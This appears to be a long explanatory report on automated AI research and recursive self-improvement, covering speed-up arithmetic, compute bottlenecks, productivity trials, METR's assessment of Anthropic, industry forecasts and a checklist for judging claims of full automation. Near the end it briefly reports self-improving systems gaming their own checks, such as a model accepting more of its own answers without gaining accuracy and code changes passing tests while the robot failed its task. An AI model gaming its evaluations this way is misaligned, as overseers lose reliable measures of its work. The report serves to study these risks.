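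A small model may improve in post-training because it learns something that a large model already knows. Agents on PostTrainBench gained the most by teaching small models a format, and a frontier model has little to gain from that. A production team also has to combine hundreds of changes, and one that raises the maths score may lower the writing score. An agent that tunes a model for one test doesn't have this problem, which may help explain why an idea that did very well in Anthropic's weak-to-strong experiment made no clear difference to a production model.

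Some improvements do work at full scale, as the Muon optimizer did, so small experiments are still worth running. But outsiders are finding it harder to learn which ones do. Lambert warns that complete post-training at the frontier is rapidly moving out of reach for researchers without large resources, much as pre-training did by 2023. The companies that can run full-scale tests choose which results to publish.

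### After the first successor

Suppose a model does design a successor, and the successor is stronger. The next round could still disappoint. Take a model with an ability of 60 on some scale, and two possible rules for how ability passes from one generation to the next:

next = 1.1 × current

next = 36 + 0.5 × current

Both rules give a first successor of 66, so the first successor alone can't show which rule applies. Later generations reach 72.6 and 79.9 under the first rule and keep rising. They reach 69 and 70.5 under the second and never exceed 72. The second rule reasonably describes a self-training loop whose labels get worse each round or that runs out of suitable tasks.

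Newer models seem to be better at making models. Anthropic's scores on PostTrainBench rose with each of three successive releases, and Sol beat GPT-5.5 by 11.5 points on the Lite version. Self-improvement can compound only if this is true. But people designed those newer models, usually with more computing power and better data, so the rising scores don't show how much of the progress came from the previous model's help. Measuring that would take something like the swap test for harnesses, with the old model and the new one each training a successor.

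Outsiders can't follow the trend in OpenAI's own measure, the RSI Index, either. OpenAI launched its next flagship model two months later, and the results tables in the launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, do not include the index.

The open models may provide an answer sooner. Frontis calls its model "generation 1" and says it will release the tasks, code and parameters. Another group could have Frontis-MA1 build new tasks and train a second generation, then have the original model do the same on an equal budget and compare the results. With 35 billion parameters, the model is small enough that university groups could probably afford to repeat this for several generations.

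## How much faster research goes when parts of it are automated

A company can finish its next frontier model sooner if agents do part of the work, although no laboratory has publicly shown a model designing a frontier successor by itself. The time saved depends largely on the work that is left to people.

### The part that stays slow

Suppose a project takes one unit of time and AI makes a share *p* of the work *s* times faster. That share now takes *p*/*s*, and the rest still takes 1 − *p*. The whole project therefore becomes faster by a factor of

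speed-up = 1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

If AI makes 90% of the work 20 times faster, the project takes 0.1 + 0.045 = 0.145 of the original time, so it goes about 6.9 times as fast. Even if AI did that 90% instantly, the other 10% would take as long as before, so the project could go at most 10 times as fast.

The steps that aren't automated limit how much faster the whole project can go, which computer engineers know as Amdahl's law. Anthropic has already run into this limit, because its agents now write code faster than people can review it. In the invented arithmetic project, AI could do most of the work in 31 of the 40 hours. If it did all 31 hours of work instantly, the other nine hours would still limit the speed-up to about 4.4 times.

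Past a certain point, automating a larger share of the tasks speeds up research more than making AI faster at the tasks it already does. In the 90% example, doubling AI's speed from 20 to 40 times raises the overall speedup from 6.9 to 8.2 times. Halving the human share from 10% to 5% instead raises it to 10.3 times. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) builds an economic model around this difference, in which better technology both gets more research out of each chip and shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do.

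The formula assumes that researchers keep doing the same tasks in the same proportions. In practice, they do more of the tasks that automation has made faster, for example by running an extra experiment instead of arguing about whether it would work. The true speed-up can therefore be higher than the formula allows.

### Waiting for chips

Researchers also need computing power for their experiments, and agents can't write more of it. Economists handle this with a production function, a formula for how much output a mixture of inputs produces. Let K be the computing available for experiments and L the amount of research labour, whether people or AI supply it. With equal weights, a common version is

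output = (½ K^ρ + ½ L^ρ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

The number σ is the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is low, the inputs have to be used together, like buses and drivers. When σ is 1, the formula becomes √(K × L).

Suppose K and L both start at 1. Agents then multiply research labour by 100 while computing stays fixed:

| Elasticity σ | Output after a hundredfold rise in labour |
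|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 1.0 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 |
| 1 | 10 |
| 2.58 | 35 |

At an elasticity of 0.5, even infinite labour could only double output. People can therefore agree about what agents can do and still disagree about whether an intelligence explosion will follow.

Both sides have a reasonable argument. More thought can replace some computing, because a careful researcher designs better experiments and tests more ideas on small models. But somebody eventually has to test an idea at a realistic size, since the worse idea can look better in small tests, as in the example of the two invented training recipes.

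Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to measure σ from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in those years, and a company that can easily replace staff with chips should respond by buying far more computing per employee. For example, if salaries double relative to the price of computing and the company then uses four times as much computing per employee, σ is 2.

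This method gives a σ of 2.58, which means that labour and computing replace each other easily. But it treats a given amount of computing as equally useful in every year, although an experiment near the size of the latest models needs far more computing now than in 2016. When Whitfill and Wu counted near-frontier experiments instead of raw computing, they got a σ of −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

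The two estimates differ because the price of raw computing fell relative to wages, while the price of a near-frontier experiment rose faster than wages. Companies spent a growing share of their money on computing throughout. This suggests they were switching to a cheaper input if we use the price of raw computing, but that they couldn't do without a more expensive one if we use the price of an experiment.

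The data are too limited to show which count is right. There are only 27 observations, one per company per year, and the headcounts include sales and operations staff. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research computing, so they assumed it was always a third of training computing, a ratio that a news report gave for OpenAI in 2024. The second estimate controls for training computing, so the assumed ratio adds no information, and the result depends entirely on how headcounts varied with wages and chip prices.

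There may be no single figure for how much automation speeds up research. Agents sped up the NanoGPT code with trials that took minutes, whereas a change to pre-training may need a trial that costs millions of dollars. Agents also run on chips, so a company that adds more of them may have fewer chips left for experiments. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) treats computing for agents, for experiments and for the final training run as separate possible bottlenecks, along with data and human labour.

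### When progress speeds itself up

Agents might get more work out of a company's fixed supply of chips by making AI software more efficient. That would give the company more research labour, which could make further efficiency gains, though these would be harder to find once the easy ones were used up.

To see which effect wins, suppose that agents do all the research and labour is the only input that matters. Let *r* be the number of times software efficiency doubles whenever cumulative research effort doubles. Each doubling of cumulative effort takes twice as much work as the one before, but the agents now work 2^r times as fast. The time it takes therefore changes by a factor of

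2 / 2^r = 2^(1 − r)

If the first doubling takes 12 months, the next ones take:

| r | Second doubling | Third doubling | Fourth doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 2 | 6 months | 3 months | 1.5 months |

Progress speeds itself up only if *r* is above 1, meaning that each doubling of cumulative research effort more than doubles the efficiency of AI software. The times in the last row add up to less than 24 months, however many doublings there are. No real process can keep doubling forever in a finite time, so *r* would have to fall at some point, for instance as the software approached the best efficiency that the chips allow.

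The condition is harder to meet if research needs experiments. If σ is 1 and computing counts for half, research output grows only with the square root of efficiency, so *r* has to exceed 2. If σ is below 1, Whitfill and Wu show that progress accelerates only if each improvement makes the next proportional improvement easier to find. If that were true, research would have accelerated even with a fixed number of people and no AI, which they consider fairly implausible.

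Ege Erdil and colleagues estimated *r* in 2024 for several kinds of software. It was about 0.8 for the chess program Stockfish, slightly below the threshold of 1, but above 1 in some other fields. Whitfill and Wu describe this evidence as imperfect and mixed. In 2025 Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden of the research group Forethought put *r* for AI software at 1.2 as a best guess, with a range from 0.4 to 3.6 that includes both a slowdown and an explosion.

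Sceptics often cite *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), in which the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues concluded that they are. Keeping up the steady doubling of transistors per chip took more than 18 times as many researchers in 2014 as in the early 1970s. Across the US economy, the research needed for a given rate of growth doubled about every 13 years.

But ideas can get harder to find while *r* stays well above 1. An 18-fold rise in researchers is just over four doublings, and transistor counts doubled about 20 times over the same period, so *r* is about 5 for chips. If chips could have done the research, progress would have sped up greatly, even though each doubling took more work than the last.

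However, this reply attributes all the progress to researchers. Chip companies also spent far more on factories and equipment over those decades, just as AI companies have bought far more computing. If some of the past progress in AI software came from bigger experiments, estimates of *r* that count only researchers are too high. Nobody has a good way to separate the effects of staff and computing, because both grew at the same time.

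### Eight times the code

Direct measurements avoid some of these assumptions. The typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, after four years in which the figure hardly changed. Claude writes more than 80% of the code the company merges, and Anthropic's leaders estimate that the share is 90% or more when scripts and experimental code are included.

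Anthropic says the eightfold rise almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity, because it measures quantity and not quality. In March 2026 the company polled 130 people in its research teams. The median respondent estimated that they produced about four times as much with Claude Mythos Preview as they would have with no AI, on projects they would have worked on anyway. Anthropic expects the true figure was somewhat lower.

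Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* is more dismissive, describing the survey as "mostly capturing vibes". It objects that "four times as much output" might mean four times as many finished tasks, four times the speed or four times the value, which can be very different. A researcher who makes ten charts in the time one used to take is working ten times as fast, but the extra nine charts may be worth very little. In a survey METR (2026) published in May, the median respondent reported working three times as fast but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value.

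Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, worked out how much extra research eight times the code might represent, though some of his colleagues disagree with his conclusion. Suppose that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps with nothing else. If coding and other work have an elasticity of 1, research output rises by

8^0.5 ≈ 2.8

Research output is estimated to rise by a factor of between 2.7 and 3, and this hardly depends on the elasticity of substitution, which measures how easily code and other research work can replace each other. If researchers need the two in nearly fixed proportions, they will have moved time away from coding, so AI must have made each hour of coding more than 20 times as productive for them to write eight times as much code. If one easily replaces the other, they will have spent more of their time coding, and a speed-up of about five times is enough.

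Amdahl's law can't explain the figures, because it assumes that the mix of tasks stays fixed. If it did, people who spent half their time coding could at most double the code they wrote, even if coding became instant. Either researchers have changed what they do or much of the new code is unnecessary.

Some of the extra code is probably just longer code for the same work. In METR's first trial, developers may have written around 1.8 times as many lines for the same kind of task when they used AI. Correcting for that, and assuming that AI helps less with the most important code, lowers Kwa's estimate from 2.8 to about 2. Researchers also build tools they would never have written by hand, and some may write more code because it has become more fun. But AI presumably also helps with reading, planning and writing. If it made that work 1.3 times as productive, the estimate of 2.8 would rise to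 3.2. Kwa settles on about 2.5.

A company's research progress depends on computing as well as labour, so a researcher getting 2.5 times as much done speeds up the whole company by less than 2.5 times. Kwa uses a rough formula in which labour has a weight of 0.55 and computing 0.45. If computing stays fixed, 2.8 times the labour gives only about 1.8 times the progress, and doubling progress takes about 3.5 times the labour.

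### Trials with and without AI

In the first half of 2025, METR ran a controlled trial in which experienced open-source developers could use AI on only some of their tasks, chosen at random. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers believed that AI had made them about 20% faster, which is the main reason to distrust survey estimates like those of Anthropic's staff.

The trial tested tools from early 2025, so the slowdown is weak evidence about current models. The developers also knew the software very well, so the trial may have understated how much AI could help people working on unfamiliar code. The gap between the effect developers believed the tools had and the measured effect is likely to last longer, though people who have used agents for longer may judge the effect more accurately.

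*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) reports that a growing number of developers refused to take part in METR's second trial, which began in August 2025, because they didn't want to do any tasks without AI. If the people who gain most from AI stay away, the trial will understate the speed-up. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, which may have attracted different people. It is also hard to measure how long a task took when a developer was running several agents on different tasks at once.

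METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) reports a pilot from November that avoids the first problem by giving everyone AI. Participants had eight hours of active work to speed up a script that fine-tunes a model, and METR randomly assigned each of them Claude Fable 5 or the older Claude Opus 4.6. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus group's eight-hour results, a 1.8-fold speed-up.

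That figure compares Fable 5 with Opus 4.6, so if Opus already helped, it understates how much Fable helps compared with no AI. Multiplying it by an earlier estimate for Opus would be unreliable, because the tasks and people would differ. The figure may overstate the benefit for research in general, since making a script faster is a well-specified task, the kind agents do best. Measuring the gain in hours can also exaggerate it. If the Opus group had nearly stopped making progress by the afternoon, Fable users needed only a slightly better result to appear several hours ahead.

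### Bottlenecks that move

These trials measure single tasks, and a company can finish its tasks faster without producing much more. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) compared companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times, using records of 300 million work events at 718 companies, including code changes and calendar entries. Both simple assistants and agents raised coding productivity, but the amount of finished software rose less.

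The main obstacle with agents was code review. Reviews took longer, and reviewers wrote more comments and sent a larger share of changes back for revision, so part of the problem is the quality of the code, not only its quantity. Few of these companies do AI research, but the pattern matches what Anthropic has found in its own reviews. Anthropic now has Claude read every proposed change before it can merge. This automates more of the work, but it also makes the company rely more on a model to find another model's mistakes.

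For *AI in Science: Early Insights* (2026), Codreanu and colleagues surveyed 637 scientists in the US and UK, who said AI saved them nearly seven hours a week on average. In a 40-hour week, that would let them do the same work about 1.2 times as fast. But 41% said their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown, compared with about 25% who said it had shrunk. Codreanu and colleagues conclude that when AI makes some stages of research easier, the bottleneck moves to later stages, such as testing and checking.

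The scientists estimated the seven hours themselves, so they could be as wrong as the developers were in 2025. The estimate also leaves out any improvement in the work itself. A longer backlog can help, because someone with 50 ideas can pick a better one to test than someone with five. Most sciences depend on laboratories or patients, but an AI researcher can often test an idea by running a program. The survey is therefore better evidence that bottlenecks move than of how severe they will be in AI research.

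### METR's assessment of Anthropic

To learn whether automating parts of research leads to better models sooner, an evaluator has to measure the models. METR spent 11 weeks at Anthropic from August to October 2026, interviewing about 15 employees and examining internal data. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concludes that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

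The main public evidence is an index that combines the results of many benchmarks. *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) reports that the index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses of the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. METR said it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that the team was not unanimous.

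Including unreleased models changed the result. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that an earlier estimate by Anthropic was about 1.7. With released models alone, one could also argue that Mythos Preview was a single jump and that the pace had otherwise stayed the same. The newer internal models make that much harder to believe.

The 1.9 might still be too high as a measure of acceleration. Anthropic may have had an unusually slow period before October 2025, so that a return to its normal pace would look like a speed-up. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4. The 1.9 could also be too low, because many of the benchmarks are nearly saturated and can't show much more improvement. Nobody knows how closely progress on these benchmarks tracks progress on open-ended work, where recent agents still did badly.

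METR tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the acceleration by October 2026, though other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. One Anthropic researcher thought hiring was the biggest factor. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause. If the 80% estimate is right, AI alone raised the pace to about 1.7 times the old rate.

Anthropic said in August that AI was speeding up its research "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that the private version of the same document put the central estimate just below 2, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the company's July models had already crossed its early warning threshold. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on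 the grounds that it could help competitors, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement on the most important points. They have some reason to, since METR took no payment and its conclusions were not especially welcome to Anthropic.

Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, also reports that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop the pace from increasing further over the next year. This is important if true, but the details are redacted.

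### From faster models back to faster researchers

Anthropic staff said in informal polls on the company's chat system in October that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their work. METR treated this as very loose evidence. The figure may be compatible with a doubling of progress, although it sounds absurdly high by comparison.

Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains how. A model's ability depends on the computing that goes into training it and on how efficiently the software uses that computing. Suppose that each used to contribute half of the progress. If computing keeps growing at the old rate, software has to improve three times as fast for the total to double:

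(2 − 0.5) / 0.5 = 3

Software improvements need both labour and experiments. If the two have equal weight and an elasticity of substitution of 1, tripling software progress without more experiments takes 3² = 9 times the labour. Cotra allows for uncertainty and estimates four to nine times as much labour. She then raises the figure to perhaps ten, because several months of faster progress have already used up some of the easier ideas.

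Cotra's estimate of ten is far above Kwa's 2.5, partly because Kwa used code figures from months earlier and assumed that AI helps only with coding. Cotra's result also depends heavily on METR's estimate. If progress was 1.3 times as fast, software improved only 1.6 times as fast, and the same calculation gives about 2.6 times the labour, close to Kwa's figure. Cotra's ten is close to the staff's 12, but this is weak support for either number because hers comes from a simple model with round numbers and the staff's comes from emoji votes.

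The same arithmetic is a rough test of the compute bottleneck. With an elasticity of 0.5 and equal weights, no amount of extra labour could more than double the rate of software progress. If software really is improving three times as fast, either compute limits progress less than those values imply, or agents have found ways to run more experiments on the same compute, for instance by making the code for each one run faster. An elasticity of 0.5 remains possible if software is improving only 1.6 times as fast. METR saw Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress, which might narrow this down, but Anthropic redacted them.

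## What researchers and companies forecast, and how full automation would be recognised

METR estimates that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast, but people there still direct the research. Several people in the industry have forecast when AI research will be fully automated, though they don't all mean the same thing by that.

### The dates

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said in October 2025 that the company thought it "plausible" to have an intern-level research assistant by September 2026 and "a legitimate AI researcher" by March 2028 (Chen, 2026, *OpenAI says it reached its goal of creating an automated research intern*). Harvey (2025), in *Sam Altman Reveals OpenAI's Plan to Fully Automate AI Researchers by 2028*, took the 2028 goal to mean an AI that handles entire research projects by itself. By September 2026, OpenAI was describing its aim as an automated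 researcher that works "under human supervision". Fortune (2026) adds that such a system could set its own research questions, which the intern doesn't do.

March 2028 is OpenAI's own target, so the company has some control over whether it meets it. OpenAI announced the intern on schedule, but it had defined the term and did the measuring itself. It also says it should not necessarily pursue rapid recursive self-improvement, so it might miss the date by choice.

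In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark put the chance of "no-human-involved AI R&D" by the end of 2028 at "60%+" in *Automating AI Research* (Clark, 2026). He defined this as a system that "could plausibly autonomously build its own successor". The version he gave Axios, reported in *Behind the Curtain*, is stricter because the system must actually do this, without help, when someone tells it to "Make a better version of yourself". A company could meet the May definition by judging that a model is able to build a successor.

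The Decoder's *Anthropic co-founder maps out how recursive AI improvement could outpace the humans* reports that Clark also gave a 30% chance by 2027. If that means the end of 2027, the other 30 percentage points fall in 2028. If no such system has arrived by then, his numbers imply a 43% chance (0.30/0.70) that one arrives in 2028.

Elon Musk expects full automation sooner. In March 2026 he said that people were "gradually getting less and less in the loop" on xAI's Grok models, according to ABC News' *Will AI models achieve the ability to improve autonomously?* (2026). TeamDay's *Recursive Self-Improvement*, a page of quotations, reports that he said full automation might come at the end of the year, "but not later than next year".

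### Clark's reasons and the sceptics' replies

Clark argues mainly from benchmarks. The best score on SWE-Bench rose from about 2% in late 2023 to 93.9%. On CORE-Bench, which tests whether agents can reproduce published results from a paper's code, it rose from about 21.5% to 95.5% in 15 months. The length of tasks that models complete with a 50% success rate grew from about 30 seconds in 2022 to about 12 hours in 2026. Clark accepts that every benchmark has flaws and relies on the overall trend. This is reasonable if the flaws differ between benchmarks, but these tests all have clear measures of success, so adding more of them provides little evidence about research without such measures.

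Clark doesn't think AI can yet invent radical new ideas. Nothing has replaced Move 37, a startling move that the program AlphaGo played against a Go champion in 2016, and he counts this as weak evidence against his forecast. The mathematical proofs of the following months have made that doubt much weaker. Clark thought a small model could train its successor from start to finish within a year or two. He expects this to be harder for frontier models, because they cost far more and depend on the work of a great many people.

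John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, told ABC News that a kind of recursive self-improvement has been going on for years, since people use each generation of models to write code for the next. He thinks attempts to have models train better models have brought minor improvements but no big creative leaps. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the nonprofit Future of Life Institute, replied that companies are now much closer to those leaps, and pointed to the growing share of research that Claude does at Anthropic. That evidence doesn't answer Thickstun's point about creativity, because the share could grow quickly and still stall when only the hardest work remains.

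Another sceptic, Yang, says in Der Spiegel (2026) that a truly self-learning system would need only the instruction to develop a superintelligence and would work out the smaller tasks itself. With today's models, people still decide which part of the code to improve. Yang also says that AI is too poor at judging its own results, so Anthropic's developers have to check its code line by line. This second objection is getting weaker now that Claude also reviews every code change at Anthropic.

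Yang's single instruction is almost the same test as Clark's "Make a better version of yourself". Yang and Clark therefore disagree about how close today's models are to passing it, and agreeing on a definition would not resolve the disagreement.

### What people may still do in an "automated" laboratory

Other disagreements are largely about what terms mean. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026), in *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, asked researchers about "ASARA" (AI systems for AI R&D automation), defined as systems that "meaningfully contribute to the development of frontier AI models". To avoid steering the answers, they chose this definition over an earlier, narrower one that required AI that could replace any remote research worker at a leading company. Agents at OpenAI and Anthropic already meet the broader definition.

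| Term | What AI must do | What people may still do | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Automated AI R&D" (Toner and colleagues) | Speed up AI research in any way | Almost everything | Already true |
| "ASARA" (Field and colleagues) | Contribute meaningfully to frontier models | Most of the research | Already true |
| "Automated AI researcher" (OpenAI) | Do research, including choosing questions | Supervise | Target of March 2028 |
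| "No-human-involved AI R&D" (Clark) | Be able to build its own successor | Nothing | 60%+ by the end of 2028 |

A laboratory where one person approved the large training runs and agents did everything else would meet the first three definitions but not Clark's. Two people could therefore disagree about whether AI research had become fully automated without either being wrong about what happens in the laboratory.

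Whether that one person matters depends on what they do. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the whole research organisation, including how much of each AI model's possible contribution reaches the next one and how long that takes. If a new model could make research 40% faster, but only half of its useful contributions get through testing and into the next model, the real gain is about 20%. A person who approves a run in an afternoon hardly changes this figure or the delay, whereas a committee that takes three months slows every round. The self-improvement loop can therefore be nearly closed with people still in it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) sensibly calls for anyone who claims autonomous self-improvement to specify how much people are involved and where.

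### Interviews with 25 researchers

In August and September 2025, Field and colleagues interviewed 25 researchers, all who had agreed out of the 182 invited. Seven worked at frontier companies, four had previously worked at one, and nine were academics. The rest came from other companies and nonprofits.

Seventeen of the 25 people interviewed described a similar path, with AI becoming very good at coding, then at machine-learning research. Fifteen distinguished having ideas from carrying them out, and often expected having ideas to be harder to automate. Two thought that producing ideas would be easy but telling good ones from bad would be difficult. Only two clearly rejected the possibility of recursive self-improvement, but 16 interviews included technical doubts about explosive growth. Chips were the constraint mentioned most often, in 11 interviews. Twenty people considered the automation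 of AI research one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI.

Researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automation through steady improvement. Academics were more divided, and several expected major obstacles. One doctoral student argued that nobody can predict which ideas will change the field, so it is hard to train a model to have them. A professor saw no obstacle to automating a doctoral student's work.

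Each side had an explanation for the other's views. Company researchers said they had repeatedly seen arguments against progress turn out false, and that their leaders encouraged them to discuss recursive improvement. Academics described a culture that rewards criticism, where someone who raises the subject risks being "derided for being a bit of a crackpot". Others pointed out that believers tend to join the companies, which have investors to impress. These explanations may all be true, but they don't show which group is right.

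In the interviews, one company researcher planned on the length of task that models can do doubling every four months, and thought 40-hour tasks were perhaps five doublings away. On that schedule, models would reach tasks of five or six hours by May 2026 and 40 hours by spring 2027. In May 2026 Clark reported about 12 hours, so progress was ahead of the researcher's schedule, at least on tasks with a clear measure of success.

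The sample was small and not random, and people who find the subject silly may have been less likely to take part. Field devised the categories for the answers alone, and Claude sorted participants' positions for the charts. The split between companies and universities is plausible, but the exact counts deserve little weight, and at least one is inconsistent within the paper. According to the abstract, 17 of the 25 participants expected companies to increasingly reserve their best research systems for internal use, but in the results section the figure is half of the 20 who gave a clear answer. Those who expected secrecy mostly mentioned competitors and scarce chips, and those who expected public release mentioned the need for revenue.

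A year later, Field wrote in the newsletter The Attack Surface that the industry has a history of overpromising, but that recursive self-improvement is "no longer safe to dismiss as promotional hype".

Participants also suggested milestones, such as an AI that trains a seven-billion-parameter model by itself. Agents in PostTrainBench already post-train models of up to four billion parameters, which comes fairly close, yet almost nobody thinks AI research is nearly automated as a result. A forecasting researcher had predicted this sort of problem with "red lines", thresholds that would trigger a response from companies or governments. The researcher expected that defining a threshold more precisely would make it match the danger it stands for less closely.

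### Four pictures of what happens next

At the July 2025 workshop on automating AI R&D, people with strong views mostly expected either rapid progress to very advanced AI or slower progress that levels off. Toner and colleagues found that they often talked past each other because they had different pictures of how automation works:

| Picture | Assumption | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Explosion | Each gain speeds up the next, so bottlenecks soon give way | Productivity rises 10-fold, then 100-fold and more, and people drop out |
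| Fizzle | AI takes over more work, but further gains become too hard to find | Abilities level off early despite high automation |
| Amdahl's law | AI can't do some essential tasks | People remain, and set the pace |
| Expanding pie | Progress keeps creating tasks that only people can do | Research may go very fast, with people still central |

If a company reported that AI now does 90% of its research tasks, the figure would be compatible with four different forecasts. Someone who expects an explosion would say that the last 10% will soon follow. Someone applying Amdahl's law would say that research can go at most ten times as fast. On the expanding-pie view, next year's list will contain new tasks. On the fizzle view, even automating 100% of the tasks would not keep progress going.

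METR's finding of a twofold speed-up at Anthropic has the same weakness, because research could double in speed whether it is heading for an intelligence explosion or a limit. In an older example from Toner and colleagues, models at the time had trouble using a mouse and keyboard. One person could see this as a sign of limited intelligence, and another as a software fault that would soon be fixed. Toner and colleagues concluded that it may be difficult to detect an intelligence explosion in advance or to rule one out.

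Some evidence would better distinguish these pictures. If researchers keep moving to kinds of work that didn't exist before, the expanding pie becomes more likely. If a company uses most of its experimental computing for experiments that AI designed, its managers must trust the models' research taste. In a fizzle, progress would slow even though AI did nearly all the work.

Toner and colleagues also suggest arranging tests in levels, from engineering through experiments and ideas to strategy, and timing how long AI takes to master each level. Results for the top levels may come only shortly before full automation, so the time between the lower levels might be the only early warning. That warning would be a poor one if, as sceptics believe, choosing a research direction is a different kind of problem from writing code.

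### Five levels, and the "last AI built by humans"

A scale of automation could at least make claims easier to compare. In September 2026, Yi Duan and colleagues proposed one with five levels in *The Last AI Built by Humans*. According to Live Science's *Could AI ever build itself?*, people largely lead development at the lower levels, and systems at the higher levels are increasingly able to identify their own weaknesses. *Compile Once, Run Cheap* (2026), a robotics paper, summarises the scale as running from carrying out improvements to improving the improvement process itself. Duan and colleagues' subtitle, *Toward Genuine Recursive Self-Improvement*, suggests they think the genuine kind is still to come. OpenAI's intern, which carries out tasks that people define, would presumably be near the bottom of the scale.

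A single scale works badly for systems that are advanced in one way and not in another. Hyperagents belong at the top because they rewrite the part of their own code that makes improvements, but near the bottom because people gave them their tasks and scores. Chen and colleagues describe a different five-level scale by Wang and colleagues, which ranks systems by what they change, from a single output up to the criteria for success. Reporting both what a system changes and who directs it would help.

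### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company can meet by either observing or expecting the acceleration. In an amended securities filing on November 10, 2026, Anthropic said it had met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, "rather than on what we have observed from current models".

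The statement is therefore partly a forecast. Including expected progress makes sense for a safety policy, because a company that waits until it has measured the acceleration may have too little time to prepare. But outsiders can't easily check the statement, since the evidence includes plans for models that don't exist yet.

The threshold also concerns speed, not full automation. A company could double its pace while people still make every important decision, or it could remove people and go no faster because it doesn't have enough chips.

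### A checklist for claims of full automation

If a company announces that its model has built a stronger successor without human help, the answers to these questions would show how much of the work the model did.

1. **Who chose the question?** An instruction to make a better model leaves far more to the system than an instruction to reduce mistakes in arithmetic. Even a vague instruction can hide human choices, as when GPT-5.6 Sol post-trained Luna with a recipe that people had mostly developed. A full record of instructions, including any that people gave halfway through, would settle this.

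2. **Who set the score?** A fully automated system has to decide for itself what counts as progress while it works, but someone else has to set the final exam. Chen and colleagues describe a model that accepted more and more of its own answers while its accuracy on hidden questions stayed the same. In a robotics study, changes kept passing their tests although the robot never completed its task. Of the 90 studies of recursive self-improvement that they examined, 60% tested the result on tasks that had played no part in choosing between versions.

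3. **How many attempts did the company discard, and who discarded them?** In *Compile Once, Run Cheap*, a model wrote reusable skills for simulated robots. Each of the seven that passed cost less than $10 to write, but the 20 attempts cost $384 in total, or about $55 for each success. If a person picked the best of 20 successors, that person also supplied some of the judgement that the company credits to the model. Running the whole process again would help to show whether the success was luck, but only 22% of the 90 studies tested the results of two or more repeat runs.

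4. **Did the gain hold at full scale?** The first public demonstration will probably involve a small model, as Clark expects. It would be an important result, but it would leave open whether the method works for a frontier model. A company claiming more should give the successor's size and cost.

5. **Did the next round go better?** This is the hardest of the three tests of a self-improving agent, and it takes a swap test between the old model and its successor. A company can't complete one until the successor has built a model of its own, so convincing evidence will arrive at least one generation late. If the company keeps those models to itself, outsiders may have to wait longer still.
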